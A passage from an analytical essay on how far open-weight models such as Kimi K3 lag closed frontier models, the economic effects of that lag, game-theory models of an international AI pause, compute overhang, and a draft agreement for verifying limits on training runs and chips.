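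| Raschka, July 2026 | General capability | Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Leading open models | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber capability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, November 2026 | General capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because people measure it at different times. After an open model comes out, its lag grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it. Moonshot published the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November, 100 days after those of K3. If no better open model appeared in between, the lag grew from 95 days to 195, then dropped to 64 when K3.1 Pro came out. By 3 December it was back up to 93. Estimates of six months and three months, made a few weeks apart, can therefore both be right.

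People also disagree about which closed model K3 equalled. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thinks the gap has closed to "a matter of weeks". That estimate makes sense if K3 equals Fable 5, which had been on sale for a little over five weeks when Moonshot announced K3, but few testers think it does. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, puts the gap at four months or more, most likely six, and expects K3 to do worse in practical work than on benchmarks. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 465*, also suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to the tests. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but Moonshot itself admits to a noticeable gap in user experience.

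The lag at release probably matters most to a closed developer deciding whether to build an upgrade, because it sets how long the developer can sell without a free equivalent. K3's lag of 95 days is slightly longer than the twelve weeks in which Zhang, Zhang and Xu estimate that a frontier model loses half its share of revenue on OpenRouter. A closed model has usually lost much of its market share by the time an open model catches up.

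### Is the lag shrinking?

AISI's figures suggest that the gap between open and closed models is narrowing, at least up to the middle of 2026, but Epoch AI's general index showed it widening slightly. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) measures progress by the length of tasks that models can finish, in hours of human work. It puts open models about 4.4 months behind and finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

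One forecast of this kind has already failed. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend in one Artificial Analysis index and found that the gap would vanish on 3 December. On 3 December, Raschka put the gap at 93 days, using a different index from the same company. Dborin himself had not believed the forecast. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed just under five months for the whole period.

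*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why straight lines fit badly. It divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and autonomous agents. Each began when a closed developer found a new method and jumped ahead, and others then worked out what it had done. The time open models took to match the closed model that started the era halved from each era to the next. Three eras give only two halvings, which is weak evidence for a trend. But if the pattern holds, a closed developer can still gain a period without competition from free models by inventing something new, which gives it a reason to keep spending on research.

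### Distillation and hardware

How quickly followers catch up depends partly on what they can learn from the leader. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot of taking about 3.4 million exchanges from Claude to train its models, about a quarter of the number Anthropic attributed to MiniMax. The accusation predates K3, so it is weak evidence of how Moonshot built that model. Mowshowitz calls K3 "somewhat distilled", while Lambert thinks distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree".

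K3's uneven performance gives some support to the accusation. Closed models refuse many requests for help with hacking, so a model that learned mainly from their answers should be good at web design and poor at breaking into computers, as K3 is. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the weak cyber results. A company with less compute might instead have used it on skills that more customers pay for.

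Distillation cannot explain K3's design, because a model's answers do not reveal how it was designed. Moonshot says changes to architecture and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, released a year earlier, at turning compute into capability. That is close to the factor of 2.8 a year implied by Ho and colleagues' estimate for algorithmic progress in general. Lambert traces one of the changes to academic work from late 2024. This is also a knowledge spillover, but closed developers cannot stop it by policing their customers.

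If Lambert is right about distillation, the open-weight route is less likely to work, because Moonshot could keep advancing the frontier, though perhaps more slowly, after the leaders cut back.

A shortage of chips, by contrast, lengthens the lag. Lambert describes joking with Moonshot's researchers that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand top-end chips to work with, which shocked them. He adds that Chinese developers have had fewer customers to serve, so they could use more of their compute for training. That advantage shrinks when a model attracts as many customers as K3 did, because chips used to serve them can't be used to train K4.

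Hardware also limits who can use an open model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. For someone who cannot rent a cluster of 64 chips, the practical lag may therefore be much longer than K3's 95 days.

### Prices and usage

K3 costs half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol per output token, but the average task costs $0.94 with K3 and $1.04 with Sol, a difference of only 10%, according to Artificial Analysis figures reported by The Decoder. K3 must therefore use roughly one and a half to two times as many tokens per task. Fable 5 costs $2.75 per task, according to Artificial Analysis figures reported by Flanders-China.

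The large discounts are on open models that are further behind. GLM-5.2 costs $0.32 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.04. AISI found the same pattern on the cyber test tasks that both models in a pair always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. So customers save little by choosing K3 over Sol for near-frontier capability, but a great deal if they can accept last year's capability. This probably puts more pressure on the cheaper closed models, such as Sonnet 5, than on the best ones. But developers also use revenue from those cheaper models to build the next frontier model.

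Developers of closed models have cut prices somewhat. But Anthropic's discounts and price cuts came to only 3.5% of its third-quarter revenue, and competition from OpenAI and Google could explain all of them.

Usage of open models has grown quickly. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March. The comparison overstates the relative usage of open models because the two figures are months apart and OpenAI's excludes ChatGPT. Sellers also usually earn far less per token on open models. Still, Cloutier and colleagues see a real change since DeepSeek-R1, which they say nobody used for economically valuable work. They think K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

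### Revenue and funding since July

If K3 took many customers from closed developers, the loss should have begun to show in the third quarter of 2026. Instead, Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% and OpenAI's by about 50%. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing. At the end of November, its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target.

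*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) links the stall to GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model, as did company insiders. There is some evidence for this. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts GPT-6.2's share of software developers' spending at 5.9%, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. But the article also dates GPT-6.2's release to 17 November, so the model was on sale for only the last two weeks of the two flat months. Something else probably held OpenAI back in October, possibly K3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out at the start of September, or the end of the rush to try GPT-6.

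Anthropic's performance makes it less likely that K3 is the main cause of OpenAI's trouble. Both companies compete with the same free models, and Anthropic depends more on coding, where K3 is strong, so if K3 were the main cause, Anthropic should be suffering at least as much. Yet in November investors put $81 billion into Anthropic's stock-market flotation, the largest ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That was slightly less than expected, and free models may partly explain the shortfall.

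OpenAI has found it harder to raise money. Huxiu reports that the company cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised about $11 billion by 6 November. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, 80% more than it planned in January. But it is a long way from running out. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (Park [박], 2026), a Korean news report, puts its cash at the end of September at more than $130 billion, nearly three years' worth at this year's rate. The same report puts its commitments to buy compute at about $750 billion by the end of the decade. If free models ever leave OpenAI with a debt overhang that stops it from building a model, those commitments are the likely reason.

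The data company PitchBook put OpenAI and Anthropic's share of American venture capital at over 60%, but the figure covers only the first half of 2026, so it doesn't measure K3's effect. The Axios writer who reported it had predicted in early 2025 that DeepSeek could be an "extinction-level event" for venture funds that bet on frontier developers. The writer admits that OpenAI and Anthropic then released much stronger models and earned far more.

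Borrowing for data centres has accelerated. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that AI bonds from the largest technology companies will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. This increase is weak evidence about the frontier, and a fall would have been more informative, because a data centre can earn money by running either K3 or Claude.

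The best closed models also kept improving. On the index Raschka uses, no closed model had reached 337 points before September, but Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 368 by 3 December. The independent evaluator METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up.

### What would identify an effect

None of these figures show what would have happened without K3. Suppose a closed developer's revenue grows by 50% in a quarter, and that free models have taken 5% of the sales it would otherwise have made. Its revenue would have grown by 58% without them, but nobody could tell that from the 50% figure, especially when demand is growing this fast. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of compute to produce them. In such a market, a customer who leaves for a free model may release chips for another customer who was waiting.

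Forecasts made in advance are one substitute for a comparison group. Epoch AI had projected the capital spending of the largest cloud companies, and by June 2026 spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with the projection. Strong open models had been available for well over a year by then. If they had greatly reduced total investment, spending should have fallen below the projection, unless something else raised it by a similar amount. As with borrowing, though, total spending could stay on track while spending on frontier training fell.

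A better test would compare different kinds of work. K3 is close to the frontier in building web pages but far from it in breaking into computers. Suppose closed developers' revenue from both grew by 50% a quarter before July, and afterwards revenue from web pages grew by 30% while revenue from security work still grew by 50%. The gap of 20 percentage points would estimate K3's effect, as long as nothing else affected web development at the same time. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It needs monthly revenue and prices by type of task, which OpenAI and Anthropic have but do not publish. It would also miss customers who choose one model for everything.

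Researchers could also compare businesses and government agencies that are free to switch to K3 with similar ones that cannot use a Chinese model or are too small to run one. If the first group spent less on closed models than the second after 27 July, K3 would be the obvious explanation.

Even a clear loss of revenue would not prove that the frontier had slowed, because a developer might cut salaries or marketing first, or borrow more. To trace the effect on training, someone would need to see how much compute the developer budgeted for its next run before and after K3, and the reasons for any change. Investors' reactions could help test the financing part of the argument. An unexpected release should raise borrowing costs more for companies that depend on selling frontier models than for companies that mainly rent out chips. For K3, the day to examine is 16 July, because investors already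 knew by 27 July that the weights were coming.

### Developers that keep their best models closed

The open-weight route also depends on developers continuing to publish, and some of the strongest have stopped. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was closer to the frontier at release than K3 was two years later. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which customers can use only through Meta's own service. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's general index, a level closed models had reached by early February. Kimi K2.6, an open model released twelve days later, scored 151.6, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed in November. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the open-weight lag at release that April might have been two months instead of five. The scores have wide margins of error, so the true difference could be much smaller.

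Alibaba, by contrast, decided to publish the weights of Qwen3.8 Max, and Mozilla reports that a major American developer has returned to open weights too. Lambert thinks Chinese developers first published their weights to win users, attention and feedback, particularly in California. A company needs those things less once it is famous. In the week of K3's launch, President Xi Jinping publicly committed China's AI industry to open source, which may keep some developers publishing after their commercial reasons have weakened.

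A developer can also limit what it publishes. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data before releasing its weights. This makes the free model safer but not much less useful to most customers, so it should do little to relieve the competitive pressure on closed developers. Keeping the best model closed and publishing a weaker one would relieve that pressure much more.

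New publishers of open weights may replace those that leave, but their models start further behind the frontier. Amazon released the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December, 175 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure. Two days later, Ergo was 177 days behind and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If Moonshot had kept K3.1 Pro closed, the gap between open models and the frontier could have been almost twice as long, depending on how close other Chinese open models came.

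## Game-theory models of a pause between rivals

Free models have not visibly slowed frontier AI development so far, so a slowdown in the next few years would probably need companies or governments to agree to hold back. Each would have to trust its rivals to keep the agreement. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when that trust makes sense.

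### Why promises fail

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) gives an example with two countries, a leader and a follower. Each cell of the table lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Each of the two countries values its survival at 1 and full control of advanced AI at 4. Each expects half of the control if both pause or both develop AI, and all of it if it develops AI while the other pauses. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys all this value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, while developing AI alone is worth 0.8 × (1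 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the follower pauses, the leader gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the follower advances, the leader gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. The follower faces the same choice, so both advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5. A promise to pause doesn't change these payoffs. Companies have a similar problem. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 acknowledging that competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone.

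Breaking out has a payoff 0.7 higher than pausing, so a certain fine of more than 0.7 would deter it. If the chance of getting caught is only 10%, the fine has to exceed 7. Nobody can easily impose a fine on a great power the way a government can on a company. In Gan's example, the other country instead responds to a breakout by racing too, which cuts the payoff from breaking out by 2.2, from 3.2 to 1.0. A country will then keep to the pause if its chance of getting caught in time is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. The threat is credible because a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by continuing to wait.

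Rivals that face a series of decisions can also punish each other for earlier ones. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that repeatedly decide how fast to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in most economic and military tasks. A country that speeds up may lose its rival's cooperation in every later round. But the game ends when someone builds AGI, so the threat of losing cooperation works best while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon.

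### When fear of AI makes a pause stable

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, argues that AI can be dangerous enough to remove a country's incentive to break a mutual pause. Suppose a country that builds superintelligence alone has probability q of losing control of it. The country loses D if that happens and gains W otherwise. If a mutual pause is worth zero, building alone is worse than pausing when q is greater than W/(W + D). If D is nine times W, that means any risk above 10%. Above the threshold, the race becomes a stag hunt, in which each country prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Abraham and colleagues find a similar change when the shared risk from speeding up outweighs the advantage a country expects to gain by it.

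In Gan's example, the switch happens if the risk from a lone breakout rises from 20% to about 34%. At 40%, a country's payoff from breaking out alone is 2.2, less than the 2.5 from a mutual pause. But its payoff is only 0.4 if it waits while its rival advances, so it should pause only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too.

The post quotes a critic, Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence is a poor comparison because a country can't retaliate once its rival controls a superintelligence. The post correctly replies that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be. But how sure each country needs to be that the other will comply does depend on it, so Ash's worry is a good reason to want strong verification even in a stag hunt.

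Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, starting from assumptions often used to justify racing. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a race to build it also raises the risk of war between great powers, so countries that put survival first should prefer to cooperate.

Unequal countries may disagree about whether to pause. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of losing control. In the version of their model where the winner gets everything and a small lead matters a lot, their formulas imply that two equal countries will race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and above that each will pause regardless. If one country is instead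 far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, and losing control is twice as bad as winning is good, the leader will pause and the follower will race, whatever the other does. One weakness of the model is that a country can pause and still win, so "pausing" is closer to slow, careful development than to a halt.

### How long a leader can stop alone

*America First*, an essay from August 2026, examines whether the United States could slow AI development even if China did not, since the case for a joint agreement rests on the assumption that China would otherwise overtake it. In Gan's model, a leader six months ahead can stop development for about a year.

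The model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, the leader needs another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each month, the follower progresses through its own research and closes a fixed share of its gap with the leader through knowledge spillover.

Suppose the follower is 30 points behind and gains 5 points a month, 1 from its own research and 4 from spillover. The leader also gains 5 points a month, so its lead is six months. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn from it as the gap narrows. At 15 points behind, the follower gains 2 points a month from spillover, and near the end it relies almost entirely on its own research. It catches up after about 12 months, twice the original lead. In general, if the follower gains a points a month from its own research and spillover closes a share δ of the remaining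 gap each month, it needs ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months to close an initial gap of G points.

In Gan's full version, the follower's own research also speeds up as its compute grows and its models improve. Spillover provides 81% of the follower's progress at the start and closes 10.6% of the gap each month. Gan calculated these figures from the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. The model therefore shows how a leader could have twice as long as its lead suggests, but it isn't evidence that a real leader does.

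In Gan's simulation, a race at full speed has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The risk falls to 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, and to 27% if both countries pause for 12 months. But a joint pause can last longer, which lowers the risk to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36. These figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79%.

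The total risk can rise if only the leader slows down. A cap on the leader's monthly risk lowers the danger from its own AI but raises the total risk from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader most in the last and most dangerous stage, which gives the follower time to reach that stage too.

### Why an agreement has a clock

If the follower breaks out during a joint pause, the leader has to discover it and restart before the follower catches up. Gan calls the time available for this the response window. Monitoring produces findings at random, at an average rate of m per month, so a country that breaks out is caught within a window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). To reach the 32% needed for deterrence, m × w must be at least 0.383. A 12-month window therefore requires at least 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

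Gan assumes that monitoring at a rate of m costs each country 27m, which comes to 0.86 at the start. Each country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from cooperating, so an agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter both countries costs each of them no more than that. With these numbers, the window must be at least 6.9 months.

The window shrinks because compute keeps growing during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. If both countries comply, neither country's AI improves, so the gap between them stays the same. But a follower that breaks out later has more compute and closes the gap faster.

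| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost of monitoring passes the gain from pausing at month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter a breakout, but both would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

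Deterrence here means only that a country would not gain, on average, by breaking out. A country that tried anyway would succeed about 68% of the time. Keeping that chance below 10% would require six times as much monitoring at the start, at a cost of 5.2. A government would agree to this only if monitoring cost less than a third of what Gan assumes.

### What the date depends on

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost as illustrations, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The example also assumes that a restart takes no time, that the countries planned a 36-month pause, and that the follower would have 12 months to respond however late the leader broke out. Small changes to the assumptions move the date a lot.

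| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation pays |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Agreement cannot start |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Growing compute also speeds up a breakout by the leader | 12.4 |
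| The follower has as much compute as the leader and gets no spillover | Agreement cannot start |
| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| The final stage of development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

The shrinking of the window is more robust, because it happens in all of these cases as long as compute grows. How fast the window shrinks and how much time the countries need both depend on the inputs. Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal that Gan discusses, includes a pause from 2035 to 2040. That is more than three times as long as the example allows, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or larger gains from cooperation.

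Two of Gan's assumptions are especially doubtful. One is that a country wins by overtaking its paused rival. In the simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first, in month 39.6. A breakout is therefore worthwhile only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example in a cyberattack.

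The other is that a race is only moderately dangerous. The payoff table uses a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race, but the simulation gives 80%. With the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than answer a breakout by racing, so the threat of a race would not deter the follower. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation is then worthwhile only until month 10.4.

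### What published weights do to a pause

Gan says only that publication affects how knowledge spreads between countries, so the effects of open weights must be inferred from the model. While the leader is still advancing, open weights probably raise the spillover rate. If they double the share of the gap that the follower closes each month through spillover, the gap in the 30-point example shrinks to 15 points. At that gap, the follower again gains 1 point a month from its own research and 4 from spillover. If the leader then stops, the follower catches up in 6 months instead of 12. Gan's agreement requires 6.9 months, so it could not start.

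Once the leader stops, every follower keeps the higher starting point that published weights gave it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight releases, notes that differences in compute and expertise can still keep followers unequal. But a follower with a better starting point needs fewer chips to be a threat. Gan gives a formula for a follower that has to close the remaining gap entirely through its own research. An agreement can start if such a follower is six months behind and has at most about 36% of the leader's compute. The limit falls to about 11% at three months behind and about 5% at two months, which was Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on its release. More countries and companies would exceed these lower limits, and the agreement would have to monitor all of them.

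Open weights could also make a breakout less tempting, because the follower would not keep control for itself if other countries could quickly copy what it built. With equal shares of control, a breakout in Gan's example is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.6 instead of 3.2, so pausing, which is worth 2.5, becomes the better choice. But a government that breaks out in secret is unlikely to publish its model, so this would help only if the weights leaked or others soon learned to reproduce the model.

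On balance, open-weight competition probably makes a later pause harder to maintain. If an agreement limited only new frontier models, open-weight developers could continue until they reached the frontier. Anyone with enough chips could then break the pause by building on those open models to go further. To prevent this, the agreement would have to restrict new open releases near the frontier from the start, and it could not recall earlier ones.

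### What happens when a pause ends

Growing compute also causes problems at the end of a pause. Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, expects that a realistic pause would not restrict chip research, because chips have so many other uses. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing performance that a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would be 16 times as high after a ten-year pause, and developers could use all of the improvement at once. This stored-up capacity, called a compute overhang or hardware overhang, could make AI capabilities jump, leaving researchers less time to find and fix problems at each level. Belrose thinks lifting the pause gradually would only partly solve this, since the hardware available for training would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. Politics might also prevent a careful schedule.

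Gan's model contains a large overhang. After a 36-month pause, the leader has 64 times as much compute and does research eight times as fast, so the final stage takes 3.6 months instead of 18. The risk of catastrophe still falls to 2.3%, because Gan assumes that a year of safety research achieves as much with the paused models as with stronger ones. Belrose disputes this assumption. Belrose's essay treats the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020 as an earlier "pause", when safety researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and produced mostly theory, little of it useful. This is a strong objection to pausing before useful models exist, but it's weaker against Gan's pause. Belrose had GPT-4 in mind, whereas Gan's pause begins with models that can automate machine-learning engineering.

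*Against Argument from Overhang Risk*, a forum post from August 2023, replies that a pause would also reduce demand for chips, investment in research and the number of people entering the field. It argues that progress in some of these areas has to happen step by step, so developers could not use up the overhang all at once. Even if they moved quickly, the pause would leave safety researchers less time with advanced models only if progress without it would have been slower.

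Commenters on the post answer that a pause on the largest training runs would leave most of the demand for chips in place, because people would keep buying them to run existing models. Epoch AI's conclusion that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI supports the commenters. They are less convincing about the size of the overhang. One of them expects hardware to do 64 times as much per dollar after a three-year pause, assuming three generations of chips in that time. Belrose's rate gives only 2.3 times as much.

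There are few historical examples of an overhang. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event stopped progress and rapid catching up followed. The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Jet-powered cars broke the record repeatedly from 1963 to 1965 but did not quite return to the earlier trend. AI Impacts suggests that overhangs are rare because governments seldom lift bans completely, investors and talented people move elsewhere, and a pause reduces demand for the technology's main input.

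A comment on AI Impacts' blog points out that AI may be different if compute limits its progress, because compute will keep getting cheaper during a pause. The land speed record supports this, since racing cars accounted for almost none of the demand for jet engines, which kept improving without them. Frontier training accounts for a larger share of demand for AI chips, so a pause would slow chip development somewhat, but probably not enough to prevent an overhang.

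Governments could limit the total number of AI chips as well as training runs. This would reduce the overhang and slow Gan's clock, or stop the clock if compute no longer grew. It would also make chips scarcer for everyone who only wants to run existing models.

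## Draft agreements and studies of how a pause could be verified

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 would limit the supply of chips as well as the size of training runs. Its leading members could cap yearly production of AI chips, and all members would have to stop designing faster ones. In Gan's model, both measures would slow the growth in compute that makes a long pause hard to maintain.

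Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. They think this could take decades and accept that the political will for it does not yet exist. But the draft gives numbers and procedures for an enforced pause, so readers can check where one might fail.

### Who would join and what they could train

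The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. Each council member would have a veto. A technical body would do the daily work. Its director could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, where the company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

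Other countries would have a practical reason to join, because only members could own large numbers of AI chips. The United States and China would need them to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The draft measures training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform. It sets these limits:

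| Type of training | Total compute | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| New model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only methods on an approved list |
| New model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The technical body could make exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

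DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the ceiling. An H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second when training with eight-bit numbers at half its top speed. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could repeat the DeepSeek-V3 run in three and a half days, while 16 would need six years.

This is why the draft requires monitoring only for clusters of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of exactly 16 would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ceiling, but only about ten weeks to reach the lower limit for further training of an existing model. The limit on altering existing models would therefore be harder to enforce than the limit on building new ones.

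Other proposals set much higher ceilings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals with ceilings from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes almost four months on 100,000 H100s, while 100 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time. A low ceiling leaves a larger margin for error about which models are dangerous, but inspectors must then watch far more places.

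### Finding and watching the chips

Members would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and bring it into a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. Large data centres could stay where they are, but smaller clusters might have to move into shared buildings, where their owners would use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

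The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic even by the draft's own figures. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect governments to register clusters of 10,000 chips or more on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by day 10 and clusters of 100 by day 100. They expect registering clusters of 16 to take until the second year.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping people from misusing declared chips, keeping new chips from going undeclared, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They think governments could do the first two even with a low ceiling, because inspectors would watch every declared chip and only a few factories can make new ones. The search for undeclared chips would fail first as the ceiling fell, because a small data centre looks much like any other building. Satellites can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100s but may miss smaller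 ones. Two of the eight proposals contain no measures for finding undeclared chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located data centres holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Governments should be able to do much better, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources. They could demand sales records, interview technicians and search buildings. But if they missed even 1% of the chips, or about 200,000, a secret project could use those to pass the 10²⁴ ceiling in under two hours.

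A government that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council approved it by consensus, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. The consensus rule would allow the United States or China to block an inspection of its own territory. This seems to me the most serious flaw in the draft, because these two countries most need to check on each other. Both would still have their own intelligence services, and the agreement would forbid them to interfere with each other's satellites.

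### Restricting research

A ceiling on compute wouldn't stop algorithmic progress. If efficiency tripled each year, the rate Scher and colleagues give, then after five years a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one that would have needed 243 times as much compute (2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP) at the start. Governments could keep lowering the ceiling, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers.

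The draft therefore prohibits or supervises research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, make it much cheaper to train, or undermine the monitoring. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or weather forecasting, could continue. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and think only a few hundred of them are critical to frontier development.

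*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways governments could check compliance with these rules and ranks them informally by cost and benefit. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence work the best ways to find secret projects. For known companies, the most useful tools would be programs that scan their code and their models' work for banned research. Inspectors could also check companies' training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would make it hard for a secret project to use a new discovery on any large, monitored cluster.

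Small experiments are much harder to detect. According to a study Scher cites, about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100 chips. That is below the draft's limit for monitoring, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. But many ideas fail at full scale, and researchers need more chips to find out which ones work.

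The law could still deter many researchers and investors, since most would want to avoid prison. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, then at 10% of the effort, algorithms would become only 1.7 times as efficient over five years instead of 243 times. Both the guess and the assumption that progress slows in proportion to effort are very uncertain, and both depend on people doing the research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement starts. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model but hardly any staff, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

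### From questions to force

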